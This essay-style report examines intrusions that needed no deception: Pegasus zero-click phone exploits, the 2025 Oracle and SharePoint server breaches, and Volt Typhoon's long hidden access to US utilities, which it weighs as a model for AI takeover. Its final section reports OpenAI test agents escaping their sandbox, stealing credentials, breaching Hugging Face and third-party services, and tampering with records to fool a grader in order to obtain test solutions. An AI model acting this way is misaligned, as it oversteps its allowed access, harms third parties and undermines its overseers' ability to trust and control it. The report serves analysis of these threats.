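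## Pegasus: phone infection without a click

Pegasus is spyware that governments buy to read the messages of a particular person, such as a journalist. Scanning worms and poisoned updates are not much use for this. NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, which lets its operator read a phone's encrypted messages and turn on its microphone and camera without the owner noticing. In the first Pegasus attack that researchers analysed in detail, somebody had to deceive the target into tapping a link. Later attacks required no action from the target. The maker and the kind of target stayed the same, so comparing the attacks shows what deception had contributed.

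### The text messages to Ahmed Mansoor

On 10 and 11 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages from a faked number. They promised "new secrets" about detainees tortured in the country's prisons and included a link. Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, writes in *Chasing Shadows Excerpt* (2025) that the sender meant to tempt Mansoor into opening the link. Other companies' spyware had already targeted Mansoor in 2011 and 2012. Instead of tapping the link, he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab.

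*The Million Dollar Dissident* (Marczak and Scott-Railton, 2016) reports that Citizen Lab opened the link on its own iPhone, which ran the same version of iOS as Mansoor's, and watched the phone install unknown software. The web page behind the link used three zero-days in turn, the first to run code through the browser and the other two to take control of the operating system. Apple released a patch about two weeks after Mansoor received the first message.

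The attack depended on deception, and it failed because Mansoor was suspicious. But the attacker needed only a tap from him, without a password or approval to install anything. The lure also exposed the attack because Mansoor could pass it on, and the attacker lost three zero-days.

### How NSO removed the tap

NSO seems to have been able to infect phones without a tap from the user before it targeted Mansoor. Marczak and Scott-Railton found what looks like an NSO product document from December 2013 among emails leaked from a rival, Hacking Team. It describes two ways to infect a phone remotely. The operator could send a link in an ordinary text message, or in a special type of message that made the phone open the web page by itself. By 2016, many newer phones had begun to ignore or restrict these special messages, which may be why Mansoor was sent a link he had to tap.

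Both methods led to the same kind of malicious page. The attack used deception only to get the phone to load that page, and a technical trick could do this instead whenever one was available.

Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) dates the first zero-click attacks its researchers observed to May 2018. The best-known attacks came in 2019, when NSO's customers exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature that let them infect a phone even if the target did not answer. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that 1,400 users were attacked, though only some of the attacks succeeded.

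### Why a phone processes a message before its owner sees it

Before a phone can show a message, it has to identify the type of content, decode any picture and prepare a preview. For a call, it has to start setting up the connection before it rings. It does this for strangers as well as friends, because people expect to see a finished picture when they look at the screen.

The program that decodes a picture has to interpret whatever data the sender put in the file. If the program has a flaw, a malformed file can make it overwrite memory unrelated to the picture. A skilled attacker can use this to take control of the program, and then exploit further flaws to take over the rest of the phone.

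Mansoor's phone displayed the message, but he would have had to read it, believe it and tap the link before the phone loaded the malicious page. In a zero-click attack, the exploit runs while the phone is still preparing the message for display, before the target has a chance to be suspicious. Beer and Groß (2021), of Project Zero, Google's team for studying zero-days, point out that even technically expert targets who would never tap a phishing link don't know that anyone is attacking them.

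A messaging app is in this respect an exposed service, like the Windows file sharing that WannaCry attacked, but an attacker can use a phone number or an Apple username to target a specific person.

### FORCEDENTRY: a computer built out of an image

In 2021 Citizen Lab recovered a zero-click exploit from a Saudi activist's iPhone. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) reported in *FORCEDENTRY* that it attacked Apple's image-rendering software. Citizen Lab gave a sample to Project Zero, where Beer and Groß analyzed it and ranked it among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

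The attack used a minor convenience feature in iMessage, Apple's messaging app. Apple wanted the short animations known as GIFs to loop endlessly, so the app processed each one before showing it. This processing happened outside the sealed-off compartment Apple had built for handling untrusted messages. The software also identified a file's format by its contents and ignored its name, so a file labelled as a GIF could reach the decoders for more than 20 other formats, some of them old and obscure.

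NSO's engineers chose a format from the 1990s that office scanners used for black-and-white documents. It saves space by storing the shape of each letter once and noting where to repeat it. To correct small differences between one printed "e" and another, it can also combine two patches of the image dot by dot using simple logical operations, such as making a dot black only if both original dots were black.

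Normally these operations affect only the picture, but the flaw let the exploit also apply them to the phone's memory outside the picture. Each black or white dot is one bit, a 1 or a 0, and combining bits with these few operations is enough to build any circuit a computer needs. The exploit contained more than 70,000 drawing commands that formed a small computer able to add and compare numbers. It searched the phone's memory and prepared the next stage of the attack while the phone decoded one image. Beer and Groß called this "pretty incredible, and at the same time, pretty terrifying".

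The file was disguised as a GIF, but only software handled it, and the activist formed no belief about it, so the entry belongs in the class where no person acts. Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September 2021 and a week later released a new version of iOS that decoded GIFs entirely inside the sealed compartment.

Zero-click attacks through iMessage continued after that. In *BLASTPASS* (2023), Citizen Lab describes an exploit it found on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. The attacker had sent malicious images inside the type of attachment that Apple's Wallet app uses for tickets and cards. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, records that one of the two flaws Apple fixed was in ImageIO, the same software that had identified file formats in the FORCEDENTRY attack. BLASTPASS worked on the newest version of iOS, and the phone's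 owner, unlike WannaCry's victims, had not neglected an update.

### How investigators detect an infection

When a victim sees no sign of an infection, someone else has to find the evidence. Most of it comes from Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab, which examine the phones of people who have reason to think they are targets.

Pegasus leaves traces on the phones it infects, and Amnesty International published a catalogue of them based on the phones of activists and journalists in several countries. Researchers also track the servers that the spyware relies on. NSO redesigned this network more than once, but Amnesty International says the company's repeated mistakes kept the network visible. Citizen Lab recognised the link sent to Mansoor because it led to a network of web addresses that the group had already connected to NSO.

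A captured exploit is the best evidence, because other people can test it. Google's researchers independently analyzed how FORCEDENTRY worked, and Apple found and fixed the flaws behind both FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS. So the claim that these attacks needed no action by the victim doesn't depend on trusting Citizen Lab.

Outsiders have less evidence about most individual victims. Citizen Lab states how confident it is in its findings and often withholds details to protect the victim. It may also be more certain that Pegasus was on a phone than of how it got there. Identifying the customer is even harder, and Starks (2026) notes in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that investigators rarely manage it.

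Many investigations now start with a warning from Apple, which notifies users it believes were targeted with spyware. On 13 August 2026 it sent such warnings to people in 110 countries, according to Dagens PS's *Avslöjat*. A warning is good evidence of an attack, but it doesn't establish that the attack succeeded or needed no click.

### Zero-click attacks in 2025 and 2026

One of NSO's competitors, Paragon, was also founded in Israel and sells spyware called Graphite. In January 2025, WhatsApp said Graphite had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. In June, Citizen Lab reported that Graphite had also targeted two journalists in Europe through a zero-click attack on iMessage. Later that year, WhatsApp disclosed a flaw in its apps for Apple devices. According to Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in “extremely sophisticated” attacks*, an ordinary-looking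 message could make a device process harmful content from an outside address, and attackers had used the flaw in a spyware campaign.

The first Pegasus infection that Citizen Lab confirmed in 2026 was on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates the infection to between December 2025 and January 2026 and attributes it to an iMessage zero-click exploit. Citizen Lab believes Apple has since fixed the flaw, as of iOS 18.4.1, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* dates that version to April 2025, about eight months before the infection. Either the phone was running old software or the version number is wrong. If the phone was out of date, an update would have stopped the attack and the case belongs among those caused by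 carelessness, but even then no one deceived the student.

Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) reported "with high confidence" that Pegasus had also infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. At least 14 other people in Serbia had been targets of advanced spyware that year. Some of the attacks needed no remote exploit. Amnesty International's researchers think that the authorities installed a different program, NoviSpy, on the phones of detained activists.

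Attackers can also deliver spyware through online adverts. ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* reports Citizen Lab's finding that a company called Discover-Tech delivered exploits through adverts, which infected a phone as soon as they appeared on its screen. Dozens of the infected devices belonged to journalists at Al Jazeera. The headline overstates the novelty, because Citizen Lab called this the first known zero-click infection through targeted adverts, not the first of any kind. The adverts ran in ordinary apps, including Duolingo and Yahoo Mail. The victims had to be using an app or browser, so this counts as routine action, even though the industry calls it zero-click. But they did not have to believe the advert or even notice it.

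In autumn 2026 Apple fixed a zero-day in CoreGraphics, the graphics component that also contained the FORCEDENTRY flaw. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had reported the new flaw. Apple said the flaw may have been used in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people. TechRadar's *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* says the company usually keeps this wording for state espionage. Apple has not said how the malicious file reached the victims, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they had to open it.

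### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO over the 2019 attack, and a federal court in California ruled in WhatsApp's favour in late 2024, as the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) records. A jury awarded damages in 2025. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO had told the judge that a ban could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. The company appealed, and the two sides were still filing arguments in August 2026.

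A court examined the 2019 attack and found NSO liable, which establishes the attack more firmly than a researcher's report could. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) says that NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for ways into phones beyond WhatsApp, including through browsers and operating systems, routes that a ban on using one app does not close.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. It said it had caught NSO-linked attempts to trick people into tapping malicious links, as well as test accounts that NSO had created on WhatsApp. Judge Hamilton refused on 16 October. WhatsApp had relied on a declaration by one of its own investigators and had withheld details of how he recognised NSO's activity, for fear of helping spyware companies avoid detection. The judge did not find this "clear and convincing evidence". Her ruling does not change the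 2019 findings, but NSO's part in the 2026 lures remains an allegation.

### What limits zero-click attacks

FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS refute the strictest version of the claim for human attackers. In both, an attacker got into a chosen person's phone without deceiving anyone. Such a phone could also be a route into an organisation. Pegasus lets its operator do anything on the phone that the owner can do, so attackers who infected an administrator's phone might find credentials there that they would otherwise have needed phishing to get.

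Cost is the main reason to doubt that many attackers could do this. Marczak and Scott-Railton report that Zerodium, a company that buys zero-days, paid $1 million in November 2015 for a set of iPhone exploits similar to the one in the link sent to Mansoor. That price is more than a decade old and was for an attack that needed a tap. An attack that needs no tap is harder to build and presumably costs more.

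However, buyers pay for the exploit, not for each victim. A $1 million exploit used against 1,400 people, the number NSO's customers attacked through WhatsApp in 2019, would cost about $700 per target. Governments without skilled hackers can also buy a finished service from a company like NSO. An AI system that could find and combine such flaws itself would not have to pay a dealer, although the Pegasus cases don't show that any AI system can do this.

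Zero-click exploits also tend not to last long once somebody finds them. Apple patched BLASTPASS about a week after Citizen Lab discovered it. Each use carries some risk of discovery, so attackers have a reason to save an exploit for important targets. But an invisible attack may go unnoticed for a long time, which delays the patch. NSO has also kept finding new exploits after old ones were patched. Researchers have documented its zero-click attacks in 2018, 2019, 2021, 2023 and the winter of 2025–26.

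Users can protect themselves to some extent. Beer and Groß wrote in 2021 that a zero-click exploit was "a weapon against which there is no defense", short of not using a device. Apple has since added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk that restricts what the phone will process. Apple's engineers confirmed to Citizen Lab that it blocked BLASTPASS, but it may not block everything. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, describes a video, posted on 3 November 2026, in which a research team called Calif claims to show an exploit working on an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. By 8 November the team had given no technical details and Apple had not responded, so the claim is unconfirmed. Lockdown Mode gives an attacker less software to exploit, so how well it works does not depend on how suspicious the user is.

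Attackers also still use lures. CyberScoop's *Bahrain hacked activists’ iPhones with NSO Group spyware, Citizen Lab says* reports that government hackers using Pegasus against nine Bahraini activists sent fake text messages as well as zero-click exploits. If zero-click exploits are scarce, it makes sense to try a lure first and save the exploit for people like Mansoor who don't fall for it. Attackers can also save their zero-days when a target's phone is out of date. The anoni.net report also covers an investigation by the security firm Sekoia into attackers who planted exploits on websites that their targets were likely to visit. All the flaws already had patches, so the attackers could infect visitors who had not updated their phones without using a zero-day or a deceptive message.

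The known cases probably make lures look more common than they are. WhatsApp found the 2026 lures by investigating reports from users, and Citizen Lab learned of the 2016 attack from Mansoor. But the victim of a zero-click attack usually has nothing to report until Apple sends a warning or a researcher examines the phone.

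## Servers and network devices exposed to the internet

Organisations have to expose some machines to the internet because customers, suppliers and staff working from home need to use them. They include servers running the business software that holds an organisation's accounts and documents, and the firewalls and routers that separate its network from the outside. An attacker can probe these machines at any hour without knowing any employee's name.

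In 2025, criminals used this kind of entry to break into business software made by Oracle, copied what they found and demanded money a few weeks later. A Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon used it to enter American power, water and communications companies, then did very little, in some cases for years.

### The Oracle thefts of 2025

Large organisations use Oracle E-Business Suite to manage their finances, supply chains and customer records. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* traces attempts to break into the software back to July 2025, successful break-ins to August, and extortion emails to September. The senders claimed to belong to Cl0p, an extortion brand whose users have published stolen data on its website since 2020.

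Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, give a more exact timeline. On 10 July, somebody sent suspicious traffic to Oracle servers, perhaps as a first attempt to break in, but the investigators found no sign that it worked. After Oracle released its regular July security updates, there were further attempts, some of which apparently failed, judging by errors in the server logs. By 9 August, attackers were getting in through a different part of the software, using, among others, a machine that had sent the 10 July traffic. The security firm CrowdStrike (2025) also dates the first known exploitation to 9 August.

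Executives began receiving the emails on 29 September. On 2 October Oracle suggested that the attackers had used flaws it had patched in July, but it issued an emergency patch on 4 October and another on 11 October. The attackers therefore had 51 days before they sent the emails and 56 days before the first emergency patch.

Mandiant says only that the August break-ins "may" have used a zero-day, because several exploits were in circulation and nobody had fully matched them to the flaws on Oracle's list. If the break-ins did use a zero-day, they belong in the class where no person acts, because customers had no patch to install.

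John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News (2025) in October that the campaign had affected "dozens of organizations". The investigation was still under way, so the final number may be higher. He added that some earlier Cl0p campaigns had hundreds of victims.

Hultquist didn't say which campaigns he meant, but the usual comparison is the 2023 thefts from MOVEit, a program for sending large files. Ukhanov and colleagues list MOVEit among four file-transfer products that thieves using the Cl0p name had already exploited on a large scale, mostly through zero-days, and they trace the method to late 2020. File-transfer servers attract thieves because they hold documents sent by other organisations, so a single break-in can expose data from companies that never ran the software.

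### Why nobody has to let the attacker in

A server, like a phone that receives a message, has to process requests from strangers. It must read a request before it can tell who sent it, and it must show a login page to people who haven't logged in. Well-designed software does as little as possible at this stage and keeps anything sensitive behind the login.

Sometimes programmers leave the login check off one of the software's functions, or the check itself is faulty. In other cases, the flaw is in the code that reads incoming data, as in the zero-click attacks on phones, and attackers take control before a login check can stop them. Either way, someone without an account can make the server run commands.

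Phishing is largely a way to get past a login by deceiving someone who has access. An attacker who can exploit a flaw without logging in doesn't need anyone's credentials, and so has no reason to approach the people who hold them. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 could all be exploited without logging in. They affected Microsoft SharePoint and two business software platforms, Oracle E-Business Suite and SAP NetWeaver.

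One such flaw can also let attackers into many organisations at once, because every customer runs the same code. Some search engines catalogue machines exposed to the internet, so attackers can look up who runs a product and send each of them the same request. An exploit works in much the same way on every vulnerable copy of the software, whereas a lure can fail if the person who receives it is suspicious.

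The Oracle thieves also had no need to move through the network, because, as Ukhanov and colleagues point out, the Oracle servers already held the sensitive data. Most intruders land on an unimportant machine and must move laterally to reach anything valuable, which gives defenders several chances to notice them.

### SharePoint and the shrinking time to patch

Organisations use Microsoft's SharePoint Server to store and share internal documents. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in it in July 2025, Mandiant saw "widespread exploitation". It published a count of attackers but not of victims. At least two separate groups exploited the flaw before Microsoft released patches on 20 and 21 July, and three more did so afterwards. Most of them, including a suspected Chinese espionage group, explored the systems they had entered and secured a foothold. One criminal group went on to deploy ransomware.

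Attacks on SAP NetWeaver followed a similar course that spring. At least four groups probably exploited its flaw before SAP issued a patch in April, and six more did so afterwards. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Exploits can also leak, as when a working exploit for Oracle E-Business Suite appeared in a Telegram group on 3 October, a day before the emergency patch.

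The first groups' victims had no patch to install, but many later victims had put off an update, much like the hospitals that WannaCry infected.

Mandiant analysts at Google measure the time to exploit, which is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that the attacks came before the patch. Installing updates every month would have protected an organisation from WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, but would not stop an attack that comes a week before the patch.

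In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, takes the figure to mean that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists. The average alone can't show that. If attackers exploited one flaw 56 days before its patch, as they may have done with Oracle's, and seven others on the day their patches came out, the average would be −7 days, although only one of the eight flaws was exploited before it had a patch. The figure also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most of the flaws that companies patch. It does show that prompt patching, the standard remedy for technical entry, now comes too late in some of the cases that matter most.

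Patching still limited the attackers in the Oracle campaign. The July updates seem to have stopped some early attempts, and whoever got in during August had to use another route. Ukhanov and colleagues also advised customers to block unnecessary connections from their Oracle servers to the internet, because the thieves' first program had to download the next one from outside. Blocking those connections can interrupt an attack even when the flaw is still unknown.

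### The extortion emails came after the theft

The Oracle campaign might look like phishing to anyone who knows it from its emails. The criminals sent large numbers of emails to company executives from hundreds, possibly thousands, of hijacked accounts belonging to unrelated organisations. Using real accounts made the emails look more legitimate and helped them get past spam filters.

But the emails gave the criminals no access. They arrived about seven weeks after the first known break-ins, and their main claim, that the senders had stolen the company's documents, was true for at least some recipients. To prove it, the criminals sent several organisations genuine lists of files from those organisations' servers. Where documents had been stolen, distrusting the email could not undo the theft.

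The emails threatened to publish the stolen data unless the company paid. In one case the criminals demanded up to $50 million, according to the security firm Halcyon in Bloomberg's *Oracle Apps Exploited by Hackers in New Extortion Campaign* (2025). To make money from the files, the criminals needed someone to decide to pay, but that person could decide with a fairly accurate idea of what had happened. An attacker who wanted only the documents could have skipped the emails.

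Without the extortion emails, the theft would also have stayed secret for longer. Oracle issued its emergency patch five days after the emails began. In 14% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. Thieves who never ask for money don't alert their victims this way, so the Oracle campaign may be easier to study than quieter ones that used the same method.

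### Volt Typhoon's way in

The main public account of the group Volt Typhoon is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory that CISA published on 7 February 2024 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It confirms break-ins at several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam.

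The group typically broke in by exploiting a flaw in a device at the edge of the victim's network, such as a router, a firewall or the gateway staff use to connect from home. It could find zero-days itself, but it often used exploit code that others had published for known flaws. To hide the origin of its traffic, it relayed some through hijacked home and small-office routers so old that their makers no longer supported them.

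Edge devices suit an intruder who wants long-term access. Many can't run strong security software, and Mandiant adds that they go for long periods without a restart, keep few records, and often don't appear on their owner's list of equipment to patch.

Once inside, Volt Typhoon looked for administrators' credentials. In one case, it found the credentials for an account that controlled the whole network on the firewall it had just broken into. It then copied the database where Windows networks keep every user's password in scrambled form, and probably worked out the passwords on its own computers. After that, it could log in remotely as an employee working from home would.

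From then on the group mostly used tools that were already on the victim's machines, which is called living off the land. Security software is good at spotting malicious programs, but the group was running ordinary Windows utilities from real accounts. It studied how the victim's staff behaved, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours. It also deleted selected log entries. CISA notes that many organisations have no record of what normal activity on their networks looks like, which makes such an intruder very hard to spot.

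An analyst who noticed one of these logins might well have mistaken it for the real administrator's, as the attackers clearly intended. Under this report's test, the entry still doesn't count as deceptive, because the group had already got in through a flaw in a device. In some cases the group also targeted the personal email accounts of network staff, but CISA places this after the break-in too and doesn't describe any lure.

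### How long the group stayed

CISA found signs that Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. By comparison, the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122 days. Volt Typhoon maintained its access by returning for new passwords. In one network, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

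Patching alone could not remove an intruder with valid passwords, so CISA told victims to assume the attackers controlled the whole network. It told them to disconnect the network from the internet, reset every user's password, and check the settings of every network device before reconnecting.

Long stays also mean that the records of how intruders got in are gone by the time anyone investigates. Kutscher notes that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program found on network appliances, remained for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90. When CISA says that Volt Typhoon "typically" entered through network devices, it can only be generalising from the break-ins that investigators could reconstruct. Some of the others could have begun with a phishing email that nobody will ever find, although the advisory gives no evidence of one.

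Other Chinese groups used the same kind of entry in 2025. Mandiant describes one that exploited two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. Another spied on telecommunications companies from inside their routers, where it could read unencrypted passwords passing through.

### The utility in Littleton

The best-documented victim is a small public utility in Littleton, a Massachusetts town of about 10,000 people. On a Friday in November 2023, its general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call that sounded like a scam. According to the American Public Power Association, the caller said that he was from the FBI, that Volt Typhoon had broken into the utility and about 200 other organisations, and that Lawler should click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler rang the FBI's local office to check and still wasn't convinced. On Monday several federal agents arrived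 in person. (The Record has his deputy, David Ketchen, taking the call.)

Lawler responded to a suspicious message as security training teaches, but the message was from the FBI. The attackers had entered through a flaw in a firewall. Lyons, who interviewed him for The Register, reports that the firewall's maker had patched the flaw in December 2022, but the utility's IT contractor still hadn't installed the patch in August 2023. The attackers got in because of this carelessness, and the utility has since fired the contractor.

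The intruders stayed for more than 300 days. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a short summary of an article in that magazine, says that they exploited a year-old vulnerability. The vulnerability was about a year old when the FBI called, but counting back 300 days from the call puts the break-in in January 2023, when the patch was only a few weeks old.

Accounts differ on who discovered the intruders. The Record credits the FBI's call. According to Lyons, the industrial security firm Dragos had put sensors on the utility's network in August 2023 and noticed unusual traffic to China. Both may be true, since the utility was still setting up Dragos's system when the news came. In a case study that also serves as advertising, Dragos (2025) says its analysts then traced the intruders moving between machines close to the equipment that runs the utility's power and water.

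The attackers took information about that equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Boston 25 News reports that they took no customer data and that the utility's operations were unaffected. CBS News says the utility caught them before they had operational control.

MITRE's summary credits the utility's separation of its office and control networks. That separation may have been incomplete, because Dragos says one of the utility's earlier problems was that office and control traffic shared a network, and the utility redesigned the network after the attack.

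CISA's advisory describes how Volt Typhoon, over nine months, reached a server at an unnamed water organisation. The server held saved connections to water wells, treatment plants and an electrical substation. Elsewhere, the advisory mentions a break-in through the same model of firewall as Littleton's. Few water utilities also run a substation, so both passages may well be about Littleton. If so, the advisory and the press reports describe the same case.

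### Why lasting access matters more than theft

The Oracle thieves got copies of documents. Stolen data can be valuable, but it doesn't give the thief control over anything. The victims could keep working, and once they had installed the patch and cleaned their servers, the thieves' only remaining leverage was the threat to publish.

An AI takeover, as defined at the start, requires decisive and lasting power. Hidden access to water, electricity and communications systems comes closer to providing that, because whoever has it can choose when to use it and can act in many places at once. They can also threaten to use it, which might deter people from acting against them. Volt Typhoon showed that an intruder can keep such access for years in networks whose owners believe they are in control.

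The US agencies think the Chinese government wanted this option. They say the choice of targets doesn't fit ordinary espionage, and they judge "with high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment. In a March 2024 fact sheet, CISA (2024) and its partners said the purpose was to enable disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Tim Haugh, who led the National Security Agency from 2024, told CBS that the utilities' systems had no economic or intelligence value and that "the only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict". Red Sky Alliance's *China Attacking US Infrastructure* reproduces the interview.

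China denies hacking American infrastructure, and the agencies are inferring the group's purpose from its behaviour. The inference is reasonable, since a town's water pumps have little intelligence value and CISA says the group mainly gathered information that would help with later physical attacks, such as diagrams of switchgear and control systems. It would be weaker if the group had also been collecting trade secrets.

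The comparison with takeover is also limited, because being able to cut off a city's water does not make an attacker able to govern it. A state would use such access alongside an army and a diplomatic service, which an AI system would not have at first. An AI system would also depend on the electricity grid to run its own computers, so shutting down power could hurt it as much as its opponents. The access would be most useful as a threat or a distraction, and the attacker would still need another way to gain and keep control.

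### The gap between access and physical effect

An attacker who breaks into a utility's office network still has to reach the industrial controllers that operate its pumps, valves and circuit breakers. These controllers usually sit on a separate network and differ from one plant to the next, so the attacker also has to work out what each one does and send it commands that have the intended effect.

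Volt Typhoon tested whether controllers still accepted their factory-set passwords, and in some cases the passwords it had stolen would have let it into control systems. CISA says this access could have allowed it to interfere with the cooling of server rooms or with water and energy controls. In one confirmed case, the group moved into a control system and was in a position to reach a second. CISA's advisory gives no example of the group causing a physical disruption.

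The group may have been waiting for orders, as the agencies believe, or the last step may have been harder than its access suggests. The evidence doesn't show which. The 2015 attack that cut off power in Ukraine, which Russian officers are accused of carrying out, showed that attackers can take the last step, although they had entered the power companies by phishing.

The FBI (2026) and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of attacks in the United States on a type of industrial controller used by water companies. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, and some of the attacks had degraded water operations.

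## AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026

People planned all the attacks described so far, including the worms. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could hack.

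Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents on 20 July. Hugging Face then published a long account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and OpenAI followed with a long technical report. Each company had records the other lacked. Hugging Face had its own server logs and some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from a machine they had taken over. OpenAI could read the reasoning its models had written down as they worked. The two investigations converged when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

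### How the agents got in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents left their isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the solutions to the test.

The agents needed a base on the internet, and one of them took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login. Modal's own platform was not affected. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the credentials allowed uploads, then posted them on an improvised message board where other agents could pick them up.

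Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets people upload. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a server return the contents of its own private files as though they were ordinary data. Those files included credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Later that day, agents exploited a second flaw in the same processing software to make a server run their commands.

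Like a forged token, a crafted data file of this kind misleads only a program. No employee had to open it or judge whether it was genuine, and the server followed instructions it should have rejected. Processing untrusted files on a machine with no access to valuable credentials might have helped.

### What they reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

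Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

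*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum post by skybrian, contains longer extracts from the timeline. Hugging Face writes that "No human directed the individual steps" and that most of the actions led nowhere. It also considers the weaknesses familiar and within reach of a capable human attacker. The agents' advantage was that they could try many routes, switch when blocked and return later to earlier leads. The failed attempts also made the successful ones harder for defenders to pick out.

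Once inside, the agents collected credentials and used them to reach further systems, much as Volt Typhoon had. They were far less discreet, and Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion within days. When the company tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, whereas the attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards. The company instead used an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines.

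### Whether the agents deceived anyone

Neither OpenAI's account nor Hugging Face's summary describes anyone letting the agents in because they believed something false. The exposed credentials and the open application on Modal were cases of carelessness. The servers handled the malicious datasets without any person acting.

Someone may originally have obtained the credentials by deception, since OpenAI says only that all 14 were publicly exposed, not how they came to be in the dataset. The agents probably didn't need them, though. Hugging Face lets the public open accounts and upload datasets, so the agents could perhaps have registered an account themselves. Flaws in the processing software let the agents get from an ordinary account to the company's internal systems.

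According to OpenAI, the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). They used one account to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two.

The agents came closest to involving a person on 13 July, when they used a stolen key to change a private code repository and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally review before accepting. Opening the request was enough to start an automated process that ran the agents' code, and nobody merged the change. If an employee had approved it believing that a colleague wrote it, the agents would have deceived them.

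The agents also got into the messaging platform that Hugging Face's staff used. OpenAI does not describe any message from the agents to an employee, but an intruder with that access could have written to staff from inside the company. An attack that begins without deception can therefore make it easier to deceive people later.

OpenAI found that models had tried to deceive the test's automated grader about whether they had solved tasks honestly, for instance by tampering with their own records. It found "little evidence", rather than none, of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Hugging Face also said in its first disclosure that its analysts had to separate real damage from "decoy activity", but it did not explain what the decoys were. Even if the agents meant the decoys to mislead investigators, the decoys played no part in how the agents got in, according to both companies' accounts.

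OpenAI's staff could have intervened earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to agents probing the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made some fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not suggest that an agent had persuaded staff to let the tests continue.

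### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, and OpenAI's investigation supports this. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

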